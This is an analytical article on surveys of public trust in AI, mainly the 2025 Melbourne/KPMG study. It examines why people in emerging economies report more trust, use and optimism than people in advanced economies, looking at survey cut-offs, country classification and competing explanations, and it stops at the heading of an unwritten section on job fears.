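# The divide between emerging and advanced economies in surveys of trust in AI

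## What the surveys count as trust, use and optimism

International surveys find that people in countries such as India, China, Nigeria and Brazil report trusting artificial intelligence (AI) more, using it more and being more optimistic about it than people in Western Europe, Japan or Australia. In the largest of these surveys, 57 percent of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies.

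Most of the terms in that second sentence need explaining. "Willing to trust" includes fairly lukewarm answers, and the "AI systems" differed between respondents. "Emerging" comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) list that groups the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with Nigeria.

### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is based on an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each country had between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents. Nicole Gillespie and Steve Lockey of the University of Melbourne led the survey in partnership with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It was the team's fourth. The first covered only Australia in 2020, the second five countries in 2021, and the third 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

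KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university paid for the study. The researchers say they worked independently, though they took advice from a group that included KPMG's global head of AI. KPMG has an obvious interest in the study's recommendations, which urge organisations to invest in AI governance and training, but a less obvious interest in finding a gap between countries such as Nigeria and Finland.

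Dynata, a survey panel company, supplied the respondents from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, so people who were offline could not take part. Within each country, the team matched the sample to official statistics on gender, age and region, but not on education or income. Professionals translated the questionnaire into the local languages, and other translators put it back into English as a check. The team excluded people who finished implausibly fast, failed two attention checks, or failed one and showed another sign of carelessness, such as giving the same answer to item after item.

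Each country supplied about a thousand people, so the overall figures are in effect averages of countries rather than of the world's population, and Estonia counts as much as India. The overall trust figure of 46 percent therefore gives more weight to the advanced economies, which make up 30 of the 47 countries.

### Definitions and cut-offs

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system", for instance by relying on its output or giving it personal data, in the expectation that it will work well. They distinguish this from perceived trustworthiness, the belief that AI systems are able, safe and ethically sound. A person can think a diagnostic program is accurate and still not want to give it their medical file. In practice the two are closely correlated, with a coefficient of 0.79, where 1 would mean that either one predicts the other perfectly.

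For most measures, the team asked people to answer on a five- or seven-point scale, then reported the share who answered at or above a cutoff. The table gives each cutoff and the share of all respondents who reached it.

| Measure | What people were answering | Lowest answer counted | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Seven items on willingness to rely on AI output, share information with AI, and trust it | "Somewhat willing" (7 steps) | 46% |
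| Perceived trustworthiness | Nine statements, e.g. that most AI applications produce accurate output or are safe to use | "Somewhat agree" (7 steps) | 58% |
| Acceptance | "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI" | "Moderately" (5 steps) | 72% |
| Regular use | "How often do you intentionally use AI tools", in personal life, work or studies | "Every few months" (6 answers) | 66% |
| Optimism | "To what extent do you feel" optimistic, thinking about AI | "Moderately" (5 steps) | 68% |
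| Worry | The same question, for worried | "Moderately" (5 steps) | 61% |
| Excitement | The same question, for excited | "Moderately" (5 steps) | 60% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | How the benefits of AI compare to the risks "for you personally" | Benefits "slightly outweigh" risks (7 steps) | 42% |
| Expected benefits | A list of possible good outcomes, from efficiency to fairness | "To a moderate extent" (5 steps) | 83% |
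| Concern about risks | A list of possible bad outcomes, from job loss to hacking | "To a moderate extent" (5 steps) | 79% |
| Adequate safeguards | Four statements that present laws and rules make AI use safe | "Somewhat agree" (7 steps) | 43% |
| AI knowledge | Four questions on how well people feel they understand AI and its uses | "To a moderate extent" (5 steps) | 52% |
| AI efficacy | Six statements about being able to use AI well and responsibly | "Somewhat agree" (7 steps) | 60% |
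| AI training | Any university course, workplace training, or formal or informal training elsewhere | Any one of these | 39% |

The last three rows make up what the team calls AI literacy. All three are self-reported, and the only test of knowledge was a short question on whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. Respondents also rated their confidence in governments, technology companies, universities and other bodies to use AI in the public interest, and those with at least "moderate" confidence were counted as confident.

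The cut-offs are low. Someone who is "somewhat willing" to rely on AI counts as trusting it, just as someone who is "completely willing" does. On the seven-step scale, "somewhat willing" is step 5, and even Nigeria, the most trusting of the 47 countries, averages only 5.3. The country averages come to about 4.5 for the emerging economies and 3.8 for the advanced ones, on either side of the neutral step, 4. A difference of well under one step can look large when the line between trusting and not trusting falls between the two averages.

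The definition of regular use has a similar problem at its lower end. A person who opens a chatbot four times a year could tick either "a few times a year" or "every few months", but only the second counts as regular use. The team sometimes uses the more careful phrase "regular or semi-regular". If regular use meant weekly use, the overall share of regular users would fall from 66 to 38 percent. The question asks about intentional use, so it excludes AI that works unseen, as in email filters and search engines.

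The trust and acceptance scales also treat the middle answer differently. "Neither willing nor unwilling" on the seven-step trust scale does not count as trust, but "moderately" on the five-step acceptance scale counts as acceptance. This affects one of the study's main messages, that most people are wary of trusting AI but accept its use. The 54 percent whom the team calls wary include 19 percent who chose the neutral answer. Counting the middle answer on both scales gives 65 percent for trust and 72 percent for acceptance, a difference of only 7 points. Leaving it out on both gives 46 percent for trust and 33 percent for acceptance, which makes trust more common than acceptance.

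The choice is defensible, because "moderately" expresses some approval while "neither" expresses no trust. Still, Gillespie and colleagues themselves interpret moderate acceptance as a sign of ambivalence. The choice also means that percentages for different measures should not be compared directly. Comparing emerging with advanced economies on a single measure is safer, because the cut-off is the same everywhere. It can widen or narrow a gap in the answers but cannot create one by itself.

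Respondents answered separate questions about optimism and worry, so those who were more optimistic were not necessarily less worried. Since 68 percent were optimistic and 61 percent were worried, at least 29 percent were both. Of these questions, only the one comparing benefits with risks made people weigh the good against the bad.

### One trust figure, four kinds of AI

Before answering questions about their attitudes, respondents read a short definition of AI adapted from one by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The team then randomly assigned each person to one of four topics: generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request; healthcare AI, which helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment; human resources AI, which helps managers decide on hiring and promotion; or AI systems in general. They read a description of their topic and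 answered the questions on trust, acceptance, emotions, benefits, risks and regulation with it in mind.

The headline figure for trust pools the four groups. Separately, 52 percent were willing to trust healthcare AI, 45 percent AI in general, 44 percent generative AI and 42 percent human resources AI. Healthcare AI came first in 42 of the 47 countries. About half of the answers behind "trust in AI" thus concern a tool that a doctor or a manager would operate, and which many respondents had never met. Only 18 percent of those asked about healthcare AI said they had any experience of it, and 21 percent of those asked about human resources AI. (The team put its questions about benefits and harms already experienced only to people who reported such experience.)

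The question about use came earlier in the questionnaire and covered AI tools of any kind. A respondent who regularly uses ChatGPT but distrusts a hiring program can therefore count as both a regular user of AI and distrustful of it.

Random assignment gives every country the same mixture of topics, so the mixture cannot explain why one country's figure is higher than another's. But splitting the sample makes country results for a single application less precise. A national sample of a thousand leaves about 250 people per topic, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for the full sample. Both margins rest on the generous assumption that a panel behaves like a random sample.

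Comparisons with the 2022 survey cover only the 17 countries surveyed both times and exclude generative AI, which was not included in the earlier questionnaire. The 2024 trend figure of 43 percent counts only willingness to rely on AI, whereas the headline 46 percent for trust also includes willingness to share information, which people are readier to do. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

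### Which economies are "emerging"

The study covers 17 emerging economies. Six are in Latin America (Mexico, Costa Rica, Colombia, Brazil, Chile and Argentina), five in Asia (China, India, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the UAE), three in Africa (Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa) and three in Europe (Poland, Hungary and Romania). The other 30 countries are advanced economies, although Gillespie and colleagues write 29 in one place, evidently by mistake. The 2022 survey also covered 17 countries, but only four of them (Brazil, China, India and South Africa) are emerging economies.

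The researchers report that they decided to compare emerging and advanced economies after noticing a distinct pattern in the data, and that they then adopted the IMF's classification to describe it. This is common practice, but it weakens the result somewhat. Researchers who choose a dividing line after seeing the answers tend to pick one that fits them well, and dividing countries by region, age structure or political system, say, might have worked as well or better. Because they used an existing list, however, they could not move individual countries to sharpen the contrast. A better check is whether the gap also appears in other researchers' surveys.

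The 17 emerging economies are also not a representative sample of the emerging world. The team chose countries partly for their leadership in AI, and mostly took those at or near the top of their region in an index of government readiness for AI. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) counts 154 emerging market and developing economies, which is every economy it does not class as advanced. Findings from these 17 may not apply to countries such as Bangladesh or Chad.

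The line between emerging and advanced economies is not strictly defined. CGTN's *Graphics* (2024), an explainer from the Chinese state broadcaster on why China is not classed as advanced, lists three criteria: income per person, variety of exports and integration into the global financial system. But the IMF describes its classification as "not based on strict criteria, economic or otherwise". Membership also changes. Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026 and now counts as advanced. That leaves Hungary, Poland and Romania, all of which are in the survey, as the only European Union members outside the group.

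The emerging group includes rich countries as well as poor ones. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in it along with Nigeria, the only one of the 17 that the IMF also lists as a low-income developing country. All three get more than half of their export earnings from fuel. *Advanced economies, emerging economies* (2026), an editorial by economists at the French bank BNP Paribas, puts living standards in the Gulf states level with those in advanced economies if only nationals are counted, but keeps these states in the emerging group because their economies depend on so few products. It would move Poland to the advanced group.

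The World Bank sorts countries differently, by national income per person alone. It has four groups (low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high) and revises them every July, according to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026). The high-income threshold for 2024 incomes was $13,935. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Hungary, Romania and Chile are above it, and BusinessWorld reported Costa Rica's move into the high-income group in 2025. The World Bank therefore counts seven of the 17 emerging economies as high-income, while Egypt, India and Nigeria are lower-middle-income.

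The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, uses the World Bank's income groups in its surveys on AI. Poland is therefore a high-income country in Pew's results but an emerging economy in the Melbourne ones, so the two sets of figures measure slightly different gaps between "rich" and "poor" countries.

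## How wide the divide is and which countries break it

On most measures in the Melbourne survey, emerging economies are 10 to 25 percentage points ahead of advanced ones. The table gives the averages that Gillespie and colleagues report, with the same cut-offs as before.

| Measure | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 57% | 39% | +18 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | 69% | 52% | +17 |
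| Acceptance | 84% | 65% | +19 |
| Regular use | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| Optimism | 82% | 61% | +21 |
| Excitement | 74% | 51% | +23 |
| Adequate safeguards | 55% | 37% | +18 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 38% | +12 |
| Expected benefits | 90% | 79% | +11 |
| Worry | 56% | 64% | −8 |
| Concern about risks | 78% | 79% | −1 |

Self-reported AI literacy is also higher in emerging economies, where 74 percent of people feel able to use AI effectively and 50 percent report some AI training. In advanced economies, the figures are 51 percent and 32 percent.

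Unlike the other measures, concern about risks hardly differs between the two groups, and it is high in every country, from 67 percent in China to 87 percent in Greece. Among people who had experience of the kind of AI they were asked about, those in emerging economies were slightly more likely to have seen or suffered harm from it (46 percent to 40 percent). The difference was larger for job losses (46 percent to 34 percent). A lower sense of danger therefore does not seem to explain why people in emerging economies trust AI more. However, 82 percent of those with experience in emerging economies reported benefits, compared with 65 percent in advanced economies. The gap was widest for fairness, which 66 percent in emerging economies said AI had increased, compared with 43 percent in advanced ones.

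Worry differs much less than optimism or excitement, and it does not neatly separate emerging from advanced economies. About three-quarters of Brazilians said they were worried about AI, compared with 70 percent of people in Japan and only 43 percent in China.

### How much rests on six countries

Gillespie and colleagues single out six emerging economies that show the pattern "strongly and consistently": India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Trust in these six runs from 62 percent in Saudi Arabia to 79 percent in Nigeria and averages 70 percent. The other eleven average 50 percent. Without the six, the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies shrinks from 18 points to about 11.

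This result is a simple calculation from the published country percentages, with every country weighted equally. The team does not report it. The same calculation works for three other measures.

| Measure | All 17 emerging economies | Without the six | Advanced economies | Gap with the six | Gap without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 57% | 50% | 39% | 18 | 11 |
| Regular use | 80% | 74% | 58% | 22 | 16 |
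| Adequate safeguards | 55% | 47% | 37% | 18 | 10 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 50% | 44% | 38% | 12 | 6 |

The gap in use holds up best. The gap in whether benefits outweigh risks falls by half.

This is a harsh test, because dropping the top third of any group lowers its average. If the top third of the advanced economies is dropped as well, their average falls to 35 percent and the gap is 15 points. The gap between the medians is similar, at 16 points. Brazil, the ninth of the 17 emerging economies, is at 55 percent, and the midpoint of the 30 advanced economies, between Austria and Ireland, is at 39 percent. The divide therefore remains without the six countries, although they make it look wider than it is for a typical emerging economy.

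The six are also not clearly separated from the countries below them. South Africa matches Saudi Arabia on trust, at 62 percent, and differs from the six mainly on other questions. For example, only 52 percent of South Africans think present safeguards are adequate, compared with 67 to 73 percent in the six.

The group averages give each country equal weight. Weighting countries by population would make the divide in trust look wider, because India and China would dominate the emerging group.

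How countries are classified matters less. The World Bank groups seven of the emerging economies with the 30 advanced ones as high-income countries. These 37 countries average 42 percent on trust, while the remaining ten, all middle-income, average 61 percent. The 19-point gap is about the same as with the IMF's list, even though two of the six high-trust countries, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, move to the high-income group.

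### Countries that do not fit

The two groups overlap. Trust ranges from 41 to 79 percent across the emerging economies and from 25 to 54 percent across the advanced ones. The range within each group is wider than the gap between the two averages.

Four advanced economies have a majority willing to trust AI: Norway (54 percent), Spain and Israel (both 51 percent) and Singapore (just over 50 percent). Five emerging economies do not: Argentina (46 percent), Chile, Colombia and Romania (all 45 percent) and Poland (41 percent). The margin of error could put several of the countries near 50 percent on either side of that line, but it does not explain the gap between Norway and Poland.

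Norway and Singapore resemble emerging economies in other ways. In both countries, more than 70 percent of people use AI regularly, and just over half think the safeguards are adequate. Spain and Israel resemble emerging economies less consistently. In Spain, 60 percent of people use AI regularly, which is close to the average for advanced economies, and only 36 percent of Israelis think the safeguards are adequate.

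Trust in AI is the same in Poland as in the United States and Denmark, but regular use is higher, at 69 percent. Moving Poland to the advanced group, as the BNP Paribas economists propose, would widen the trust gap slightly, to about 19 points, because Poland lowers the emerging average.

Hungary is the strangest case. There, 54 percent of people are willing to trust AI, the same share as in Norway, but only 50 percent use it regularly, the lowest share of any emerging economy and the same as in Japan. Only 19 percent have had any AI training, the lowest share of all 47 countries. The cut-off for counting someone as trusting probably explains part of this mismatch. Hungary's average trust score is 4.1 out of 7, which is ordinary for a European country and the same as in Switzerland and Greece, where only 46 percent count as trusting. So either a larger share of Hungarians scored just above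 the cut-off, or those below it scored lower.

The pattern is reversed in Lithuania, where 69 percent of respondents use AI regularly and half have had some training, but only 34 percent trust it. Trust and use are only moderately correlated among individuals, with a coefficient of 0.48, which makes such cases less surprising.

The least trusting countries are Finland (25 percent) and Japan (28 percent). Finland and Norway are neighbours with similar incomes and institutions, but their levels of trust differ by more than the averages for emerging and advanced economies do.

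### Changes from 2022 to 2024

Attitudes toward AI became less favourable in most of the 17 countries surveyed in both years. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent, and the share who saw it as trustworthy fell from 63 to 56 percent. The share who were worried about it rose from 49 to 62 percent. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent.

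Brazil changed most among the four emerging economies in the comparison. Willingness to rely on AI fell there from 67 to 53 percent, worry rose from 49 to 75 percent, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent. In India, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 72 to 55 percent, but willingness to rely on AI barely changed. In South Africa, the share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 76 to 62 percent. The steepest fall in willingness to rely on AI was in Japan, an advanced economy, where it dropped from 43 to 21 percent.

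Gillespie and colleagues found no clear difference between emerging and advanced economies in how attitudes had changed, and averages calculated from their published country scores show the same pattern. On the seven-point scale for willingness to rely on AI, the four emerging economies fell from 5.1 to 4.8 and the 13 advanced ones from 4.0 to 3.7, so the gap stayed at about one point. The gap in perceived trustworthiness also stayed the same. The gap in whether benefits outweigh risks narrowed slightly, from 0.9 to 0.8 points, because scores in Brazil and India fell sharply.

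The gap in use of AI at work did narrow, from 37 points to 30. The share of employees using it rose from 82 to 90 percent in the four emerging economies and from 45 to 60 percent in the advanced ones. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, since India and China were already at 89 percent in 2022 and had little room to rise.

People in emerging and advanced economies were equally worried about AI in 2022. By 2024, average worry on a five-point scale was slightly lower in the emerging economies (2.8) than in the advanced ones (3.0). China accounts for all of that difference. It was the only one of the 17 countries where average worry fell, and people in the other three emerging economies were as worried as those in the advanced ones.

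Results from four countries are weak evidence of a trend, especially when two of them, India and China, are among the six high-trust countries. The safest reading is that both groups became warier of AI and the gap between them stayed roughly the same.

### What other surveys find

The divide was already visible in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, when the market research company Ipsos interviewed more than 19,000 people online in 28 countries. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022), which announced the results, reported that 76 percent of people in Saudi Arabia and 70 percent in Peru thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent in the United States, 32 percent in Canada and 31 percent in France. Ipsos also asked whether people trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies.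 In China 76 percent did, and in India 68 percent, but only about a third did in Britain, France, Canada and the United States. The Forum picked countries from the two ends of the range, so these figures exaggerate the typical gap, but the gap runs in the same direction as in the Melbourne survey, which worded its questions differently.

Ipsos has repeated the survey every year since. The latest round covered 32 countries, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) summarises the results by region instead of income. It reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Grouping countries by region has some merit, because Singapore, an exception among advanced economies, is less unusual among its neighbours. In the 2025 round, more than 80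 percent of people in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly compilation of data on AI.

The two surveys show opposite trends, however. The average share of people who told Ipsos that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2024 and 59 percent in 2025. Over the three years, the share rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France. In the Melbourne survey, the share who thought benefits outweighed risks fell from 50 to 41 percent between 2022 and 2024, and Germany and France both became less favourable. The wording may explain some of this. Ipsos asks whether people agree with a general statement about products and services, while the Melbourne question is about benefits and risks to the respondent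 personally. Ipsos has also changed its list of countries over the years. Stanford HAI notes that even after the European gains, optimism in those countries remained lower than in parts of Asia and Latin America. Nervousness is found outside the West too, and in India it rose by 14 points in a single year, more than in any other country in the 2025 round.

A newer poll by the British research firm Public First includes Vietnam and Indonesia, two emerging economies missing from the Melbourne survey. The firm asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that Nigeria had the most positive balance of opinion, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada had the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. A single poll cannot support GZERO Media's description of the gap between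 countries as growing.

The size of the gap a survey finds depends heavily on which countries it includes. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll by the public relations firm Edelman, covered Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Limiting the Melbourne figures to those five countries would widen the trust gap from 18 points to 23, because Brazil and China would be the only emerging economies included, leaving out others such as Poland and Chile.

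### The English-speaking countries

Some of the sharpest differences are between rich countries. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed nine of them and found the four English-speaking ones (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) consistently more negative about AI than Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. In the English-speaking countries, 25 to 28 percent of people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, while 31 to 36 percent expected more drawbacks. In the other five, 14 to 27 percent expected more drawbacks. Spain was the most favourable, with 49 percent expecting more benefits, followed by Denmark with 42 percent.

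National income does not explain why people in some European countries are more hopeful about AI than people in others. Denmark is richer than Britain and Spain is poorer, yet people in both countries are more hopeful about AI than people in Britain.

Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) also groups Britain with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as the more anxious "anglophone countries". Ipsos found in 2026 that 62 percent of Britons said AI products and services made them nervous and 29 percent said they were excited by them, compared with averages of 50 and 51 percent across 32 countries.

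The Melbourne figures only partly support this. In the nine countries also covered by the YouGov survey, average trust in AI is about the same in the four English-speaking countries (38 percent) as in the five European ones (39 percent). But 34 percent of people in the English-speaking countries think the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 39 percent in the European ones. People in Britain or Australia seem about as willing to rely on AI as people in the five European countries, but less convinced that it will do them any good.

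## Why people in emerging economies may trust AI more

In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), which announced the results of her survey, Nicole Gillespie attributes the higher trust and use of AI in emerging economies to "the greater relative benefits and opportunities AI affords" people there and to AI's growing role in economic development. Her survey also supports two rival explanations. People in emerging economies are more confident in the rules and companies behind AI, and they say they know more about it. Some commentators instead argue that people in rich countries trust AI less because they fear losing their jobs.

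### Larger benefits where services are scarce

People in emerging economies should be more willing to rely on AI if they gain more from it. A chatbot that answers medical questions, for example, is much more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic than to someone who can see a doctor tomorrow. Gillespie and colleagues extend the argument from healthcare to language, skills and business contacts, which AI could help people acquire. They also suggest that the prospect of catching up economically encourages people to trust AI and learn to use it.

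Michael Spence (2025), a Nobel laureate in economics, describes the economic benefits in more detail in *Emerging economies optimistically embracing AI*. He gives the example of small businesses with no financial record, for which borrowing is very expensive or impossible. Once these businesses take digital payments, lenders can use AI to assess their credit from the payment data and make small loans at a profit. AI tutors can also reach people who have no classroom, and AI assistants can shorten the training of new staff. Countries can do all this without building their own models, but they need reliable electricity, affordable mobile internet and rules for sharing data safely. However, Spence mostly describes what AI could do, and his first-hand evidence of enthusiasm comes from a trip to Kazakhstan, where he met academics, policymakers and entrepreneurs.

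The Melbourne survey has more direct evidence. Averaged over twelve possible benefits, 82 percent of people with experience of AI in emerging economies reported a given benefit, compared with 65 percent in advanced economies. The gap was 21 points for enhanced creativity (80 percent versus 59) and 20 points for improved outcomes for people (84 versus 64).

People in emerging economies were also more likely to have experience with AI. Sixty percent had some experience with generative AI, compared with 45 percent in advanced economies, and 28 percent had some experience with healthcare AI, compared with 13 percent. When experience and reported benefits are combined, about 38 percent of all respondents in emerging economies reported a typical benefit, compared with about 21 percent in advanced economies.

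Nearly three-quarters of the people in emerging economies who answered about healthcare AI had no experience of it. Their trust may come from hoping that AI will improve their care, but it cannot come from improvements they have already experienced.

*What Will AI Do for Us?* (allAfrica, 2026), by Anna Barford, Anthony Mugeere and Giulia Occhini, describes a 2026 survey by the charity Restless Development and academics from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. The survey covered 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with Britain for comparison. In the lower-income countries, more than seven in ten expected AI to bring them better education and learning. Half of all respondents expected it to improve their work and economic prospects within five years, but only 14 percent said they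 already earned income directly from AI tools.

The respondents were unusually keen users. Two-thirds used AI every day, even though more than half of those in every African country surveyed except Nigeria said the cost of data limited their access. The survey is therefore better evidence of what young users hope for than of what most people in these countries think.

### The Gulf states and Latin America

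The UAE and Saudi Arabia are among the six most trusting countries in the Melbourne survey, although both are rich. If scarcity explained trust, people there should trust AI less than people in poorer emerging economies do. The argument about economic development fits these two countries better. Both depend on fuel exports, and Spence found people in Kazakhstan hoping that AI would help their economy rely less on natural resources.

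Evidence from Latin America counts against both versions of the argument. Trust there is middling, averaging 49 percent across six countries, but people expect as much benefit from AI as those in the six high-trust countries. The table gives the average scores that Gillespie and colleagues report.

| Country | Trust (out of 7) | Expected benefits (out of 5) | Adequate safeguards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
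| Nigeria | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| India | 5.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| China | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Egypt | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| UAE | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Brazil | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Costa Rica | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Mexico | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Argentina | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Chile | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Colombia | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Chileans trust AI a full point less than people in China do, even though they expect more from it. They have also had good experiences with it. Among people with experience of AI, Chile ranks third of the 47 countries for seeing it save time on repetitive tasks, behind Nigeria and Egypt.

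Expected benefits may still help explain why Latin Americans trust AI more than people in Finland or Australia, where the average score for expected benefits is about a point lower. But they do little to explain why people in some emerging economies trust AI so much more than people in others.

### Confidence in safeguards and companies

Ratings of safeguards follow trust much more closely. Across all 17 emerging economies, the correlation between a country's average trust and its average rating of safeguards is about 0.9. For trust and expected benefits, it is about 0.5. (Both figures are calculations from the published country averages.)

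People may rely on a technology they cannot check if they believe somebody competent is checking it for them. People in emerging economies are more satisfied with present safeguards than people in advanced economies, and more confident in companies to develop and use AI in the public interest. In emerging economies, 84 percent have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64 percent in advanced economies. For commercial organisations such as banks and retailers, the figures are 75 and 60 percent. In China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, more than 90 percent have confidence in big technology companies.

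Confidence in governments differs less, at 65 percent in emerging economies and 58 percent in advanced ones, because emerging economies are divided among themselves. At least half of people in Argentina, Colombia, Hungary and Romania lack confidence in their government's use of AI. Most people in China, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have confidence in it, as do most in Norway and Singapore, two advanced economies where trust in AI is unusually high. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust in government is one reason for Norway's result. Stanford HAI reports a similar pattern in Southeast Asia, where people are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Spain and Israel fit this pattern less well, since about half of people in each trust AI without much faith in the safeguards.

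It is unclear why people have confidence in the safeguards, because few know of any. Across the 47 countries, 83 percent of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. Awareness was highest in China, at 49 percent, but 69 percent of people there thought the safeguards were adequate, so at least a fifth thought so without knowing of any.

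The ratings do not follow the law very closely either. At the time of the survey, China had broad rules on AI, India was still debating a law, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE had guidelines but no comprehensive legislation. Yet about seven in ten people in each country were satisfied with the safeguards. The European Union had passed its AI Act, although companies did not yet have to comply with it. People in countries covered by the Act were no more likely to be satisfied than people in other advanced economies.

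Most people are probably judging something broader than AI law, such as whether their government and large companies generally act in their interest. Experience at work may also contribute. Among employees whose organisation uses AI, 71 percent in emerging economies think it has sufficient safeguards for responsible use, compared with 55 percent in advanced economies. However, employees may overestimate these safeguards. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2024 index which found that most executives believed their AI systems followed responsible principles, but fewer than a third had put responsible practices in place.

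### Knowledge of AI

In emerging economies, 64 percent of people say they have at least moderate knowledge of AI, compared with 46 percent in advanced economies. People in emerging economies are also more likely to report training in AI. Across the whole survey, people with AI training are almost twice as likely to trust AI as people without it. The argument is that people who understand what a system can do have less reason to fear it.

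The obvious weakness is that people rated their own knowledge. On the survey's one objective test, which asked whether three common technologies use AI, people in emerging economies knew the answer 70 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent in advanced economies. That 9-point gap is half the gap in self-rated knowledge.

Evidence also suggests that real knowledge has the opposite effect. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In one, students who scored lower on a 25-question test were more willing to use AI for their coursework. Another compared Ipsos survey data from 27 countries with a separate measure of each country's AI education, skills and jobs. People in countries with less AI expertise were more receptive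 to AI.

Tully and colleagues attribute the result to awe. People who do not know how a program can write a poem or judge a joke are more likely to find it magical, which makes them keener to use it. In the last study, the pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, and people who knew more about AI were more receptive to it.

This weakens the literacy explanation but does not fully replace it. AI specialists are concentrated in rich countries, so the comparison of 27 countries may only reflect the divide between emerging and advanced economies. The studies of individuals avoid that problem, but they measure willingness to use AI, not trust. Tully and colleagues also found that people who knew less about AI tended to see it as less capable and less ethical, and to fear it more. People in emerging economies are more likely than others to see AI as capable and ethical,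 so awe at a mysterious technology does not describe them well.

### How the beliefs fit together

To compare the explanations, Gillespie and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a set of equations that estimates how strongly several measured beliefs predict one another, to answers from 46,524 people. The model predicts trust from four factors: institutions (belief in present safeguards, plus confidence in companies, governments and other bodies), expected benefits, AI literacy and concern about risks. Trust here combines willingness to trust with perceived trustworthiness. The model then uses trust and the same four factors to predict acceptance of AI.

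| Predictor | Path to trust | Direct path to acceptance | Total path to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The numbers are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If two people differ by one standard deviation in their view of institutions but match on the other three predictors, the model predicts a difference of 0.62 standard deviations in their trust. The last column combines each predictor's direct path to acceptance with its path through trust. For institutions, this means multiplying 0.62 by 0.43, the path from trust to acceptance, and adding the direct path of 0.17.

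Together, the four predictors account for 79 percent of the variation in trust between people. With trust included, the model accounts for 72 percent of the variation in acceptance. Living in an emerging economy then adds almost nothing to the prediction of acceptance, with a path coefficient of at most 0.03. A Nigerian and a German with the same beliefs about safeguards, benefits, risks and their own knowledge would therefore accept AI to about the same degree. The published model has no path from living in an emerging economy to trust, so it is unknown how much of the gap in trust would remain between people with the same beliefs.

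This result doesn't explain why people in emerging economies hold more favourable beliefs in the first place. Gillespie and colleagues also write that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", since all the answers came from the same people in the same questionnaire. Someone who already trusts AI may assume that the safeguards are adequate, especially if they know nothing about the law. A generally hopeful person may answer every question favourably, which would make the beliefs look closely connected even if none of them influenced the others.

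Some of the questions also overlap. One of the four statements about safeguards is that there are enough of them to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI. Agreeing with that is close to saying that one trusts AI, which may be part of why the model explains so much.

Changes over time are a better test, and they do not support the model very well. Willingness to rely on AI fell between 2022 and 2024 in the countries surveyed both times, but the average rating of safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7, self-rated knowledge did not change, and expected benefits were stable in most countries. Concern about risks rose slightly, but it is the weakest predictor in the model. In Japan, where willingness to rely on AI fell most, the rating of safeguards rose from 3.3 to 3.5. In South Korea, the rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. In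 Germany both fell, which is closer to what the model would predict. Confidence in companies and governments, the other part of the institutional predictor, may also have fallen, but something outside the model still seems to have made people warier.

### Fear for jobs

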